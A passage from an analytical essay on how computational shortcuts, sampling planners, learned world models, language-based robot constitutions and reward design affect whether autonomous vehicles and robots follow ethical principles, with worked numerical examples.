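Delays also vary with the scene. In *ADPerf* (2025), Autoware's obstacle detection averaged 128 milliseconds in simulation and dropped 6.8 per cent of the lidar scans. Detection took longer when there were more objects, so a vehicle may react most slowly in a crowded street. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews the tools for controlling such delays and concludes that no combination of them can yet fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system.

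### Leaving road users out

If faster software isn't enough, designers have to make the planner's problem smaller. The earlier example, with ten road users and three yes-or-no facts about each, had 1.07 billion states. The times below assume ten million state updates a second, as before, and 100 passes through the states to solve the MDP.

| Model | States | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Ten road users together | 1.07 billion | about 3 hours |
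| Four together | 4,096 | 41 ms |
| Three together | 512 | 5 ms |
| Ten, each in a separate model | 80 | 0.8 ms |

If the other stages leave the planner 50 milliseconds, it can handle four road users. A fifth would raise the time to 328 milliseconds.

The ethical consequences depend on which road users the software leaves out. Suppose it keeps only the three nearest, and the vehicle has slowed to 10 kilometres an hour to turn across a cycle lane. Three pedestrians are standing on the pavement within 8 metres. A cyclist is 12 metres behind, riding at 6 metres a second, and will draw level in under four seconds. The software drops the cyclist because the pedestrians are closer. The planner then approves the turn whichever ethical principle it applies, because its model contains nobody the turn could hurt.

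Ranking road users by the time to a possible collision would have kept the cyclist in the calculation. The choice of ranking therefore deserves the same public scrutiny as the ethical principle, although it looks like a technical detail.

Planning for only the nearest people can work well when everyone is on foot. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, simulated a robot that had to reach a moving person in a square 50 metres wide with up to 200 other people. With 200 people spread evenly, about 57 would be within the robot's 15-metre sensing range, but it planned for only the nearest six. It still reached its target without moving within a metre of anyone in 97 per cent of trials. The robot's top speed was 2 metres a second, so someone outside the nearest six rarely had time to become a danger. Distance is a worse guide to danger on a street, where pedestrians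 mix with cyclists and lorries.

### One road user at a time

Ten separate models of eight states each have only 80 states in total and include everyone, but they omit the connections between people. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes a similar problem with a salad, which is ruined when each ingredient is judged separately.

A pedestrian may be about to step out on the vehicle's right while a cyclist rides on its left. The pedestrian's model outputs a swerve to the left, which is the worst option for the cyclist.

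Designers can catch this error by adding up each action's scores across all the models, because swerving's total then includes its bad score in the cyclist's model. But this doesn't catch a conflict that arises later. Suppose the pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of stepping out. Keeping speed is safe in the pedestrian's model because the vehicle can swerve later, and safe in the cyclist's model because the vehicle can stay in its lane. The scores therefore add up to no risk, but the vehicle can't both swerve and stay in its lane. Keeping speed actually carries a 1 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian or the cyclist, which slowing down early could avoid.

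A compromise is to model together only the people who could restrict the vehicle at the same moment. The pedestrian and the cyclist would share a model of 64 states, and the other eight road users would add another 64. The planner would still be very fast with 128 states, provided that someone has grouped the right people.

### Looking less far ahead

The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so shortening the planning horizon saves a lot of computation, but if the horizon is too short, the danger falls outside it.

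The delivery vehicle needs 2.4 seconds and 9.9 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour when braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. If its planner looks only one second ahead, it covers the next 8.3 metres. It therefore predicts no harm from keeping speed when a person is standing 9 metres away, although the vehicle can no longer stop in time at that braking rate. The planning horizon has to cover the stopping time plus the delay before the brakes engage, which is about 2.9 seconds in total with the average delay in He and Shi's car.

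Designers can also keep a long horizon and use longer steps, called macro-actions. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated car nine options, each a path that it follows for two seconds. Four such choices cover eight seconds and allow 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences. Half-second steps would allow 9¹⁶, or about 1.9 quadrillion. With the longer steps, the plan can't include a change of path partway through a step, though in this planner a built-in rule still adjusts the car's speed.

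### Sampling possible futures

When a parked van hides part of the crossing, the planner faces a POMDP, and its search branches on every action and every possible observation. In *DESPOT* (2016), Ye, Somani and colleagues cut the number of branches by searching only a random sample of futures. DESPOT stands for Determinized Sparse Partially Observable Tree, and it works like this:

1. The planner draws K scenarios from its belief state. Each scenario fixes a starting state, such as "child behind the van", and the random numbers that settle every later uncertainty.
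2. It tries sequences of actions in these scenarios and adds a branch only for observations that occur in at least one of them.
3. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch, and extends promising branches whose bounds are still far apart.
4. When the bounds are close enough or the time is up, the vehicle carries out the best first action. It then makes a new observation, updates its belief state and starts again.

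A full tree grows with |A|ᴰ|Z|ᴰ, where |A| is the number of actions, |Z| the number of possible observations and D the number of steps, while the sampled tree grows with |A|ᴰK. With three actions, three steps and observations covering all 30 facts about the ten road users, the full tree has about 3 × 10²⁸ branches at its deepest level. With K = 500 scenarios, the sampled tree has at most 27 × 500 = 13,500. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough even for some very large problems, and their method has steered a golf cart among pedestrians in real time.

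A policy can look good in the sample by luck. DESPOT therefore maximises

V̂(π) − λ|π|

where V̂(π) is the policy's average reward over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points in it and λ sets the penalty for each one. A complicated policy has to do clearly better than a simple one before the planner selects it.

The ethical risk of sampling falls on people in rare situations, because the sample may leave them out. If a child is behind the van once in 1,000 times, a sample of 50 scenarios contains no child 95 per cent of the time, and a sample of 500 contains none 61 per cent of the time. The planner would need about 3,000 scenarios for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With 50 equally weighted scenarios, it can also estimate the collision risk only in steps of 2 per cent, so it can't check whether an action meets a limit of 0.2 per cent. Nyberg and colleagues likewise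 warn that it is difficult to handle rare events safely with sampling methods.

Importance sampling reduces this problem. The planner puts the child in half of the scenarios and gives each of those scenarios a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the average stays correct. Jin and colleagues use the technique when they refine the car's path after their search. They apply it only to road users whose predicted paths might cross the car's, so it can't help anyone the prediction missed.

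### Speed from an assumption about knowledge

More computing power also lets a planner consider more scenarios. Jin and colleagues compared their planner, Vec-QMDP, with two others that used the same 64 scenarios. The sequential planner took 503 milliseconds, and a parallel version of it took 259. Vec-QMDP gave its best driving results in 14 milliseconds, or 65 including the prediction of other road users, which fits into a 100-millisecond cycle. The team ran it on a server processor, and earlier results suggest that a chip for cars would be about 2.2 times slower.

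Part of this speed comes from an assumption called QMDP, under which all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The processor can then solve the scenarios as separate problems in parallel. At the crossing, QMDP implies that after the first action it will be clear whether a child is behind the van, and the vehicle can then brake or drive on. The planner therefore gives no extra value to a first action that improves the view, such as moving sideways. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their planner still scored slightly higher on safety in ordinary scenes than the 259-millisecond planner, at 99.4 against 98.7 out of 100. The simulator supplied the objects already processed, so neither the times nor the scores include perception.

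In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) account for uncertainty at later steps and run the whole search on a graphics processor, with up to 60,000 simulations in parallel. On three benchmark problems, their planner was at least 20 times more efficient than an earlier parallel version of DESPOT. If such gains carry over to traffic, designers may soon no longer need the QMDP assumption.

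### What a sampling guarantee covers

Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy from a DESPOT search earns nearly as much expected reward as the best small policy. The gap shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, but in the worst case the planner may need exponentially many.

This guarantee covers average performance, so a policy can meet it despite a rare disaster if it does well otherwise. The guarantee holds only with high probability, which leaves some chance that an unrepresentative sample led to a poor policy. It also depends on the model being correct, so it doesn't apply if the designers left out the cyclist.

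Later work has closed some of these gaps. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) limits the risk of rare bad outcomes instead of the average. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree by repeated random simulation. For POMDPs, *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) provides the first probabilistic guarantees for this method after a limited number of simulations. Before that, users mostly knew only that the answer would be right eventually, which is little help when a vehicle must react to a pedestrian in time.

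### Fixing the path first

Many planners choose a path and then search only for the best speed along it. In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, this left three options per step instead of nine. The planner had half a second per decision in both cases, so with fewer options it could search more steps ahead.

| Planner, with 200 people in the square | Reached the target without moving within a metre of anyone |
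|---|---|
| Searches steering and speed together | 97% |
| Fixes a path to the target's predicted position | 66% |
| Fixes a path to the target's current position | 44% |

With 50 people, all three planners performed about equally well. In a dense crowd, a robot on a fixed path can only slow down or wait for a gap, while the other robot can walk round people. A test in an empty car park would therefore make this shortcut look harmless. (The simulated robot knew everyone's exact position and there were no walls, so the 97 per cent is probably optimistic too.)

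In a small test reported in *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent a real wheeled robot with an arm across a laboratory while a pedestrian, whose position the robot knew only roughly, crossed in front of it. Their planner rapidly generates many complete paths and uses them as macro-actions in a POMDP search. It steered the robot behind the pedestrian and on to the goal. With the same path generator but no POMDP search, the robot drove straight on and bumped into the pedestrian. With an older POMDP method using the same paths, the robot made a long detour and hit the tables.

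Liang and colleagues ran only a few trials, so their work demonstrates the method but does not measure its safety. The robot gained 800 points for reaching the goal and lost 800 for colliding with the pedestrian. Few people would accept giving those outcomes equal weight on a real pavement, and a faster search would not change the weights.

### Computing the policy in the depot

Solving the full model of ten road users takes three hours, which is far too long for a decision in traffic, but the designers could do it overnight while the vehicle is parked and store one action per state. At one byte per action, the table would take up about 1.07 gigabytes, and looking up an action would take almost no time. An eleventh road user would raise the computing time to a full day.

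This works only if the vehicle knows which state it is in. In a POMDP, the table would need an action for every belief state, and there are infinitely many. Ye and colleagues note that planners working in advance must prepare for every contingency, while a planner working on the road only has to deal with the present belief. They suggest combining the two by using a policy computed in advance wherever the search on the road stops. (A trained network is another way to prepare decisions, with different problems.)

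The ethical drawback of a policy computed in advance is that it is only as current as its model. If roadworks push pedestrians into the road at noon, a policy from the night before has no entry for that. A regulator's correction also has no effect until someone recomputes the table. Kolker and colleagues compute their ethical policies in advance too, which is easier to defend in a home where the situation changes slowly.

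### A principle that is cheaper to check

A limit on collision probability forces the planner to estimate rare events. Designers could instead require that the vehicle can always stop before the nearest point where a hidden person might appear:

vt + v²/2b ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts, b the braking rate and d the distance to that point. The check is one line of arithmetic and needs no scenarios. For a van 10 metres ahead and a braking rate of 3.5 metres per second squared, it gives the following limits.

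| Delay | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1.04 seconds (slowest 1 per cent in He and Shi's car) | 20 km/h |
| 0.52 seconds (average) | 24 km/h |
| 0.29 seconds (estimate with faster messages) | 27 km/h |

The permitted speed falls further as the vehicle gets closer, until its sensors can see behind the van. This principle therefore delays the vehicle at every parked van, even at three in the morning. Computing delays now affect the ethics directly, because a vehicle with a slower computer has to drive more slowly.

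Nyberg and colleagues reduce the unnecessary caution by tracking where a hidden road user could be. If the vehicle's sensors showed that the space behind the van was empty two seconds ago, anyone there now must have arrived since, which limits where they can be and how fast they can be moving. The planner prepares for the most likely case, in which nobody appears, but keeps a safe response ready for the worst case. The guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules and assumes the vehicle correctly detects everyone in view.

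Such methods can be fast enough on modest hardware. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a related planner on a small robot car at a junction with a blocked view. The planner's optimisation took 27 milliseconds on average and 45 at most.

Replacing the do-no-harm test with a list of forbidden actions would also save time, but the list would miss harms caused by a combination of actions.

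### When the time runs out

DESPOT and similar planners can stop at any moment and return the best action found so far, which depends on the order of the search. If the planner first simulates keeping speed and has found no collision by the deadline, the vehicle keeps its speed, even if the next simulation would have included a child.

It is safer to start with braking as the chosen action and replace it only when the search has shown that another action complies. To show this, the planner has to know how much the unexplored futures could change the result. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) calculates this by combining the probability of everything the search has not yet reached with the best and worst rewards that could occur there. The resulting bounds are certain within the model, which can include a range of possible transition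 probabilities, and they hold no matter when the search stops.

The same reasoning works for a limit on collisions. Suppose the search has covered 99.5 per cent of the probability of what could happen after the vehicle slows down, and collisions make up 0.1 per cent of the total. The true risk is then between 0.001 and 0.006, so it might exceed a limit of 0.005. If the search reaches 99.6 per cent without finding more collisions, the upper bound falls to 0.005 and the vehicle may slow down instead of stopping. Massas and Indelman's method assumes that the system knows its present state, so it doesn't yet cover the case of the child behind the van.

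### Choosing a shortcut

For the delivery vehicle, engineers could proceed in four steps:

1. Measure every stage on the vehicle itself, in crowded streets as well as empty ones, and record the slowest 1 per cent along with the average.
2. Find the largest cost. In He and Shi's car it was message passing, at 71 per cent of the delay, so simplifying the ethics would have gained almost nothing. With a planner like the Munich prototype, which would need about 270 milliseconds for 100 trajectories, planning itself would be worth shortening.
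3. Choose the shortcut whose errors the principle tolerates best. A ban on entering an occupied crossing can tolerate a horizon of a few seconds, but not a missing pedestrian. A limit on average risk can tolerate sampling if the planner samples dangerous cases more often. A duty to treat people equally can't tolerate a filter that drops children more often than adults.
4. Define a safe fallback, and have it ready before each search begins. For this vehicle it could be a braking manoeuvre that takes account of both the person ahead and the traffic behind. The controls carry it out if no approved plan arrives in time.

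The vehicle should rarely need to fall back on braking. A planner that makes ten decisions a second and misses 1 per cent of its deadlines would trigger the brakes every ten seconds on average. This repeated braking would soon put the drivers behind in more danger than anyone at the crossing.

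## Replacing hand-built models with learned ones

The shortcuts in the previous section shrink or sample a hand-built model. Designers can also let a computer learn part of the planner from data. The table shows three ways to do this and what happens to the ethical principle in each.

| What the computer learns | Where people write the principle | When most of the computing happens |
|---|---|---|
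| A world model, from video | In the score for predicted outcomes | In training and at each decision |
| How to apply written rules to images | In ordinary sentences | In training and at each decision |
| A policy, by trial and error | In the rewards or a separate rule checker | In training |

### Planning inside a learned world model

No one can write a table with an entry for every possible camera image. A learned world model doesn't need one because it calculates its predictions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, built at Meta in two stages.

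Researchers first trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the system had to predict the representation of the hidden parts. Because it did not have to predict pixels, it could ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The researchers then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the representation will change if the arm makes a given movement.

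One frame of 256 by 256 pixels holds about 197,000 numbers, and its representation is larger, at about 360,000. The encoder helps by arranging the information so that a network can predict it more easily.

To plan, the system works like this:

1. It encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new place.
2. It draws 800 random movements and predicts the representation that would follow each one.
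3. It scores each movement a by the distance between prediction and goal, E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁. Here z is the current representation, s the arm's position, P the prediction and z_g the representation of the goal.
4. It draws new movements around the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds.
5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each movement on one graphics processor. Assran and colleagues compared it with Cosmos, a model that predicts the future as video. Cosmos took 4 minutes per movement, although it tried only a tenth as many candidates. Each prediction therefore took 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 milliseconds with Cosmos.

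| Task on a real robot arm | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup to a new place | 0% | 80% |
| Move a box to a new place | 0% | 50% |

These rates are rough because each comes from only ten trials. Still, they show that a planner can work from raw images without anyone listing the objects in the scene. Speed remains a problem, since a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 133 metres in 16 seconds.

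### From 16 seconds to 11 milliseconds

Planning in learned models has since become much faster, at least in simulation. The planner in *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes an average of 10.88 milliseconds per plan, during which the delivery vehicle would travel 9 centimetres. It succeeded in 96.5 per cent of trials across four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, reaching with an arm, handling a cube and moving between two rooms. On the same tasks, an earlier planner, LeWM, took 730 milliseconds and succeeded in 82 per cent of trials.

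Part of the gain comes from a learned component that proposes a sensible first plan, so the search starts close to a good answer. The rest comes from making fewer predictions. An ordinary planner predicts the state after each stage of a plan from the state before it, while Fast-JEPA predicts the state at the end of a complete plan directly. With N candidates per round, I rounds and H stages, the ordinary method needs (NI + 1)H predictions and Fast-JEPA needs H + NI, plus H runs of the component that proposes actions. For 100 candidates, 10 rounds and 5 stages, the ordinary method needs 5,005 predictions and Fast-JEPA needs 1,005.

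This saving has an ethical cost. If the delivery vehicle scored only the end of each plan, the score would cover its arrival at the customer's door and leave out the occupied crossing it drove through on the way. The network can also predict the earlier stages, so a planner could check them all, but it would then need five predictions per candidate again. (It could at least make them in parallel.)

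*WA-JEPA* (2026) saves time by refining a single proposal instead of comparing many. On the block-pushing task, it took 32 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1,047 for LeWM, and matched LeWM's reported success rate of 96 per cent. But some ethical principles require comparing alternative plans. The Asimovian test, for example, depends on whether another plan would have avoided a harm, and a planner with one proposal has no other plan to compare.

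A fast planner can still fail when conditions change. Fast-JEPA's success rate fell to 73.8 per cent when Zhang and colleagues moved the goals or the surroundings during the task. Under strict deadlines that counted both planning and movement time, it was 87.7 per cent. None of the tasks involved people who could be hurt.

Other researchers are making the models larger. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.87 million recordings from 12 types of robot. A larger model may predict better, but each prediction takes more computation, which could offset some of the time saved by faster search methods.

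### Distance to the goal as a measure of harm

V-JEPA 2-AC's score measures only how far the predicted scene is from the goal photograph, so it is a poor guide when the right action temporarily leads away from the goal.

In the tests by Assran and colleagues, people had supplied two intermediate photographs for moving an object, one with the object grasped and one with it near its destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC with only the final photograph, and it failed in all 50 attempts with a cup and all 50 with a box. Adding a second world model, which predicts over longer periods and provides intermediate goals for the first, raised the success rate to 70 per cent with the cup and 60 per cent with the box. In simulation, the two-level planner also needed up to three times less computation.

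An ethical planner often has to accept a temporary setback of this kind. The delivery vehicle gets no closer to the customer while it waits at a crossing, so a planner that measures only distance will count the wait as a loss.

A learned model can also represent a bad outcome much like a good one. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that three common training methods all produce representations that mix tipped cups with upright ones. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials with the cup and in 41 to 76 per cent of trials near a cliff, and most of the failures were irreversible. Images of a street with a cyclist riding and of the same street with the cyclist on the ground might also have similar representations, because they are mostly identical.

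Engineers can put explicit facts back into a learned model. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found that encoders can leave out physical information that planning needs. Also training the encoders on physical measurements improved planning and let the planner account for explicit physical rules. For the delivery vehicle, engineers could train a small network to estimate the collision risk from each predicted representation, and reject every plan with an estimated risk above 0.002. Residents could then read and dispute the limit again.

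When a planner searches for the best plan, it finds the errors in the model it uses to judge plans. Suppose it considers 8,000 plans, 1,000 of them exceed the limit, and the risk network wrongly passes 1 per cent of those. About ten dangerous plans remain. If driving through the crossing saves time, those ten have the best scores, and the planner picks one of them. An error rate of 1 per cent therefore gives little protection here, and a faster planner that considers more plans is more likely to find a dangerous one that passes. Hand-written models have the same weakness, though an engineer can usually find the missing fact by reading the model.

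### What GAIA-1 does

Wayve's GAIA-1 is the best-known learned world model for driving. Gros and colleagues misdescribe it in the 2024 article that makes the inefficiency claim. They call Gaia "Wayve's autonomous driving technology", write that it learns to drive directly from raw sensor data, and treat it as an example of a vehicle that relies entirely on deep learning.

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Wayve, describes a model that generates driving videos. The model turns each image into 576 tokens, which are entries from a learned vocabulary of image patches, and predicts the next token from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. It also takes the car's speed and the curve of its path as inputs, so it can generate what the camera would record if the car steered left, but it doesn't choose whether to steer left. *A Comprehensive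 Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the GAIA models as simulators. GAIA-1 didn't run in real time, and Hu and colleagues presented its use inside driving models as a future possibility.

So GAIA-1 can't be used to judge how efficiently a learned driver handles raw data. Wayve also develops driving software that learns from sensor data, and the ethical objections of Gros and colleagues may well apply to that software, but their description of GAIA-1 isn't evidence about it.

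GAIA-1 can simulate other road users reacting to the car, which many hand-built test programs cannot. Hu and colleagues made the simulated car steer out of its lane, an error that the expert drivers in the training data would not have made. In the generated video, an oncoming vehicle manoeuvred to avoid a collision. The road users in the Munich tests could not do this. A plausible reaction in a video may still differ from what a real driver would do. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists as an open question how far realistic video improves planning, rather than merely supplying extra training data.

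### Rules in ordinary language

Google DeepMind has tried writing ethical rules in plain sentences and having a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, apply them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such a set of rules a constitution. The researchers considered hand-written laws like Asimov's too abstract, so they generated constitutions from data. Generative models produce rules to counter undesirable situations and summarise those rules. An automatic process then amends them, partly by inventing harder variations of a situation.

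For example, a first rule might forbid a robot to leave objects on the floor where people walk. A variation in which the object is a doormat shows that the rule is too broad, so the process adds an exception. An expert had to do this work by hand to add an eleventh rule to the Dutch motion planner, and automating it could remove much of the knowledge bottleneck.

Automatic amendment also raises the question of who approves the changes. The researchers found that it tends to make constitutions more general. General rules cover more cases but leave more for the model to interpret. "Keep a safe distance from vulnerable people" is easy to read and agree with, but the model still has to determine whether a teenager wearing headphones is vulnerable and whether 1.5 metres is safe. If the company switches to a newer version of the model, the robot's behaviour can change even if the constitution stays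 the same.

To test such judgements, the same researchers created the ASIMOV benchmark, which Google DeepMind has since extended twice.

| Version | Design |
|---|---|
| ASIMOV (2025) | Several sets of safety questions with text and images, which also serve to compare constitutions |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Questions based on real injury reports and on the operating limits of robots |
| ASIMOV-Agentic (2026) | Tests of whether a model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks a human for help |

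Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give two examples in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* of the common sense they want to test: a box may be too heavy to lift, and a robot shouldn't hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. A hand-built planner could follow the coffee rule only if its designers had included facts for "hot", "open cup" and "child". A vision-language model may already connect these concepts, which is the clearest advantage of using ordinary language.

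Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the third version in July together with Gemini Robotics 2, its latest set of robot models. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a test in which one model does the reasoning, another controls the movements, and the reasoning model should reject an unsafe command from the other. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and in detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it continue once the area was clear. This ability is useful, but the difficult part is recognising the person, since an engineer could write the rule in one line.

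Neither the constitution nor the benchmark guarantees safe behaviour. The robot-arm governor that missed about a third of the unacceptable tasks also relied on a language model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, and says "no single slice is a perfect barrier". Suppose each of the three layers misses 1 hazard in 100. If their errors are independent, all three miss 1 in a million. If half of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a camera that fails to show a person, all three miss at least 1 in 200.

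Large models also take time to produce an answer. If one needed a second to judge a scene, the delivery vehicle would travel 8.3 metres before it could respond. The same delay would be acceptable for a home robot handing someone a cup.

### Ethics in the reward

A trained policy is the fastest of the three replacements on the road because the search is done before the vehicle leaves. In reinforcement learning, designers usually build ethics into the rewards the policy learns from. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, 22 papers change the reward function to obtain ethical behaviour and 8 change the policy function.

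Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, asked when such rewards are certain to work. They combine three rewards:

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

R₀ rewards the system's own task, R_N punishes breaking a norm, R_E rewards praiseworthy actions, and w is the ethical weight. A large enough w provably exists if at least one policy fully satisfies the ethical objective. Every policy that doesn't fully satisfy it falls short by some amount, and raising w multiplies that shortfall until it outweighs whatever the policy gains on the task. Since there are finitely many policies to rule out, one weight is enough for all of them.

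The example is a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 points at its goal and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. It loses 10 ethical points for throwing the rubbish at another agent and earns 10 for putting it in a bin. The table gives each policy's expected value from the start, with later rewards counting for less.

| Policy | Task | Norm | Praise | Best if w is |
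|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spare the other agent but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.5, the three totals are −0.33, 2.27 and 1.79, so the agent spares its neighbour and leaves the bin empty. At 0.71 it learns to use the bin. A designer who guessed 0.5 would have produced an agent that looks well behaved but fails the principle.

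The proof is sound, but the kind of principle it covers is demanding because the system must satisfy it as fully as possible. If the ethical objective at the crossing is to minimise collisions, only stopping satisfies it fully, so the guarantee has the same drawback as a strict ranking. The guarantee is much better suited to duties that can be fulfilled completely, such as a shopping robot's duty not to steal.

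The method also saves less work than it seems to. To find the threshold of 0.7, the algorithm first calculates every policy that is best for some ethical weight, including the ethical one, so the designers already have the policy before the agent starts to learn it. The calculation takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary MDP, where n is the number of policies that are best for some weight. The game has only three such policies. For the street with ten road users, a single solution takes about three hours, so the full calculation could easily take days. Designers of a large system would more likely guess a weight and train a network, but the proof doesn't cover a network that fails to find the best policy.

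Learning has a clearer advantage when actions are continuous. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) studies households that share electricity. If a household chooses how much to consume and how much to buy, each in whole watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, it has about a million options. A third quantity with the same range would raise that to about a billion. The paper's algorithms learn a limited set of representative situations and actions instead of listing every possible one.

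The algorithms also keep learning, so they adapt when people change the ethical rewards. Chaput and colleagues see this as necessary because moral standards change. But if a policy keeps changing after its safety test, the test result applies only to the earlier version.

The experimental evidence in this field is still thin. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely share test settings and generally compare an ethical system with one that has no ethics at all. Such a comparison can show that ethical rewards have an effect, but not that they work better than a written constraint.

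### A rule checker over a trained policy

Designers can instead leave the ethics out of the rewards and check the policy's choices while it runs. Neufeld and colleagues do this with a "normative supervisor", which they tried on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. The policy learns to play for points. During the game, the supervisor uses a logic program to work out which moves the written norms permit, and the policy takes the permitted move with the highest learned value. If no move complies, the supervisor looks for the least serious violation.

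At the crossing, a trained policy might assign a value of 10 to keeping speed, 9 to slowing down and 6 to stopping. A norm against keeping speed beside a hidden area removes the first option, so the vehicle slows down. The check can take less than two milliseconds, as it did for the care robot. People can change a norm without retraining the policy.

This is an ethical governor with a learned policy behind it, and it can be equally short-sighted. A policy trained without the norms would take the narrow street beside the school every afternoon, because its value estimates assume a speed that the checker forbids around children. If designers keep the checker on during training, the policy can learn to avoid that street, but they have to retrain the policy whenever the norms change a lot.

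### Learned driving and distance rules

Some carmakers now rely heavily on learned models for driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* describes Tesla's Autopilot as a single neural network trained on data from the company's fleet. Tesla retrains the network on new situations and sends updates to the cars. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) places driving systems on a spectrum, from those with an explicit world model that generates future scenes to those in which prediction is implicit in the network.

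A network trained on human driving also learns human habits. If most drivers pass cyclists too closely, the network can learn to do the same, even though no engineer chose that distance.

Engineers can limit this by checking the network's output against explicit rules. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

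d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the vehicle's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the response time, and a is the most the vehicle might accelerate before it responds. The vehicle can count on braking at rate b, and B is the hardest braking the engineers assume for the car in front. If both are driving at 30 kilometres an hour, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 3.5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 12.5 metres. If the engineers lower B to 5, the gap shrinks to 9.9 metres.

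This is mainly a distance rule, but choosing the value of B is an ethical decision, because a lower value exposes people to more risk in exchange for smoother traffic. The wider set of rules also contains the moral idea that a vehicle must not cause a collision for which it would be to blame. These rules don't compare harms to different people or determine whether a small reduction in risk is worth an 11-second delay. In Moor's terms, a vehicle with only such rules would be an implicit ethical agent.

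The check also requires facts, such as the speed of the car in front. A network that maps images directly to steering doesn't have to output that speed, so engineers need a perception component to supply it. Even if a learned system does the driving, engineers still have to turn sensor data into facts.

### The argument over hidden values

Gros and colleagues warn that a system without explicit ethical goals may implicitly put efficiency or convenience before safety. They add that the effect of bad training data is hard to remove from a network, and that a company could struggle to explain its vehicle's decision in court.

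Learned systems still have an explicit goal function, the formula that guides their training, but being able to read it isn't much reassurance. The formula used to train GAIA-1's world model, for example, contains nothing about people. Training maximises the probability of the next image token and weights every token equally, so a distant pedestrian who fills one token counts for as much as a patch of sky.

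Their objection that deep learning adapts poorly to new situations has held up less well. V-JEPA 2-AC moved objects in two laboratories that did not appear in its robot training data. It was still sensitive to camera position, and Assran and colleagues had to try several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

Defenders of learned systems can answer that an explicit planner can't process a single camera image without learned components, and that most people can read a constitution more easily than a linear program. Both points are fair, but the second concerns the text of the principles, while the critics worry about how the system applies them.

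The difference matters most when someone wants to correct a mistake. If a council lowers the collision limit at the crossing from 0.002 to 0.001, engineers can re-solve the linear program and tell the council exactly how much delay the change will add. If the council changes a sentence in a constitution, the engineers have to run the model on many scenes to find out what effect the change has. If the principle is encoded in the rewards, they have to retrain the policy, which may then behave differently at junctions nobody had complained about.

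## Testing whether the system follows its principle

To correct a planner, people first have to notice that it chose badly and find out why. If a planner chooses among a few plans based on a few yes-or-no facts, engineers can prove whether it chooses correctly by having a program check every situation it could face. But nobody can list every way a child might appear from behind a van, so engineers have to test the whole vehicle in a sample of situations and estimate how often it goes wrong.

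### Ranking plans by their worst violation

An early proof of this kind concerned an unmanned civilian aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented a prototype in 2013 in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster followed it in 2016 with a journal article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*.

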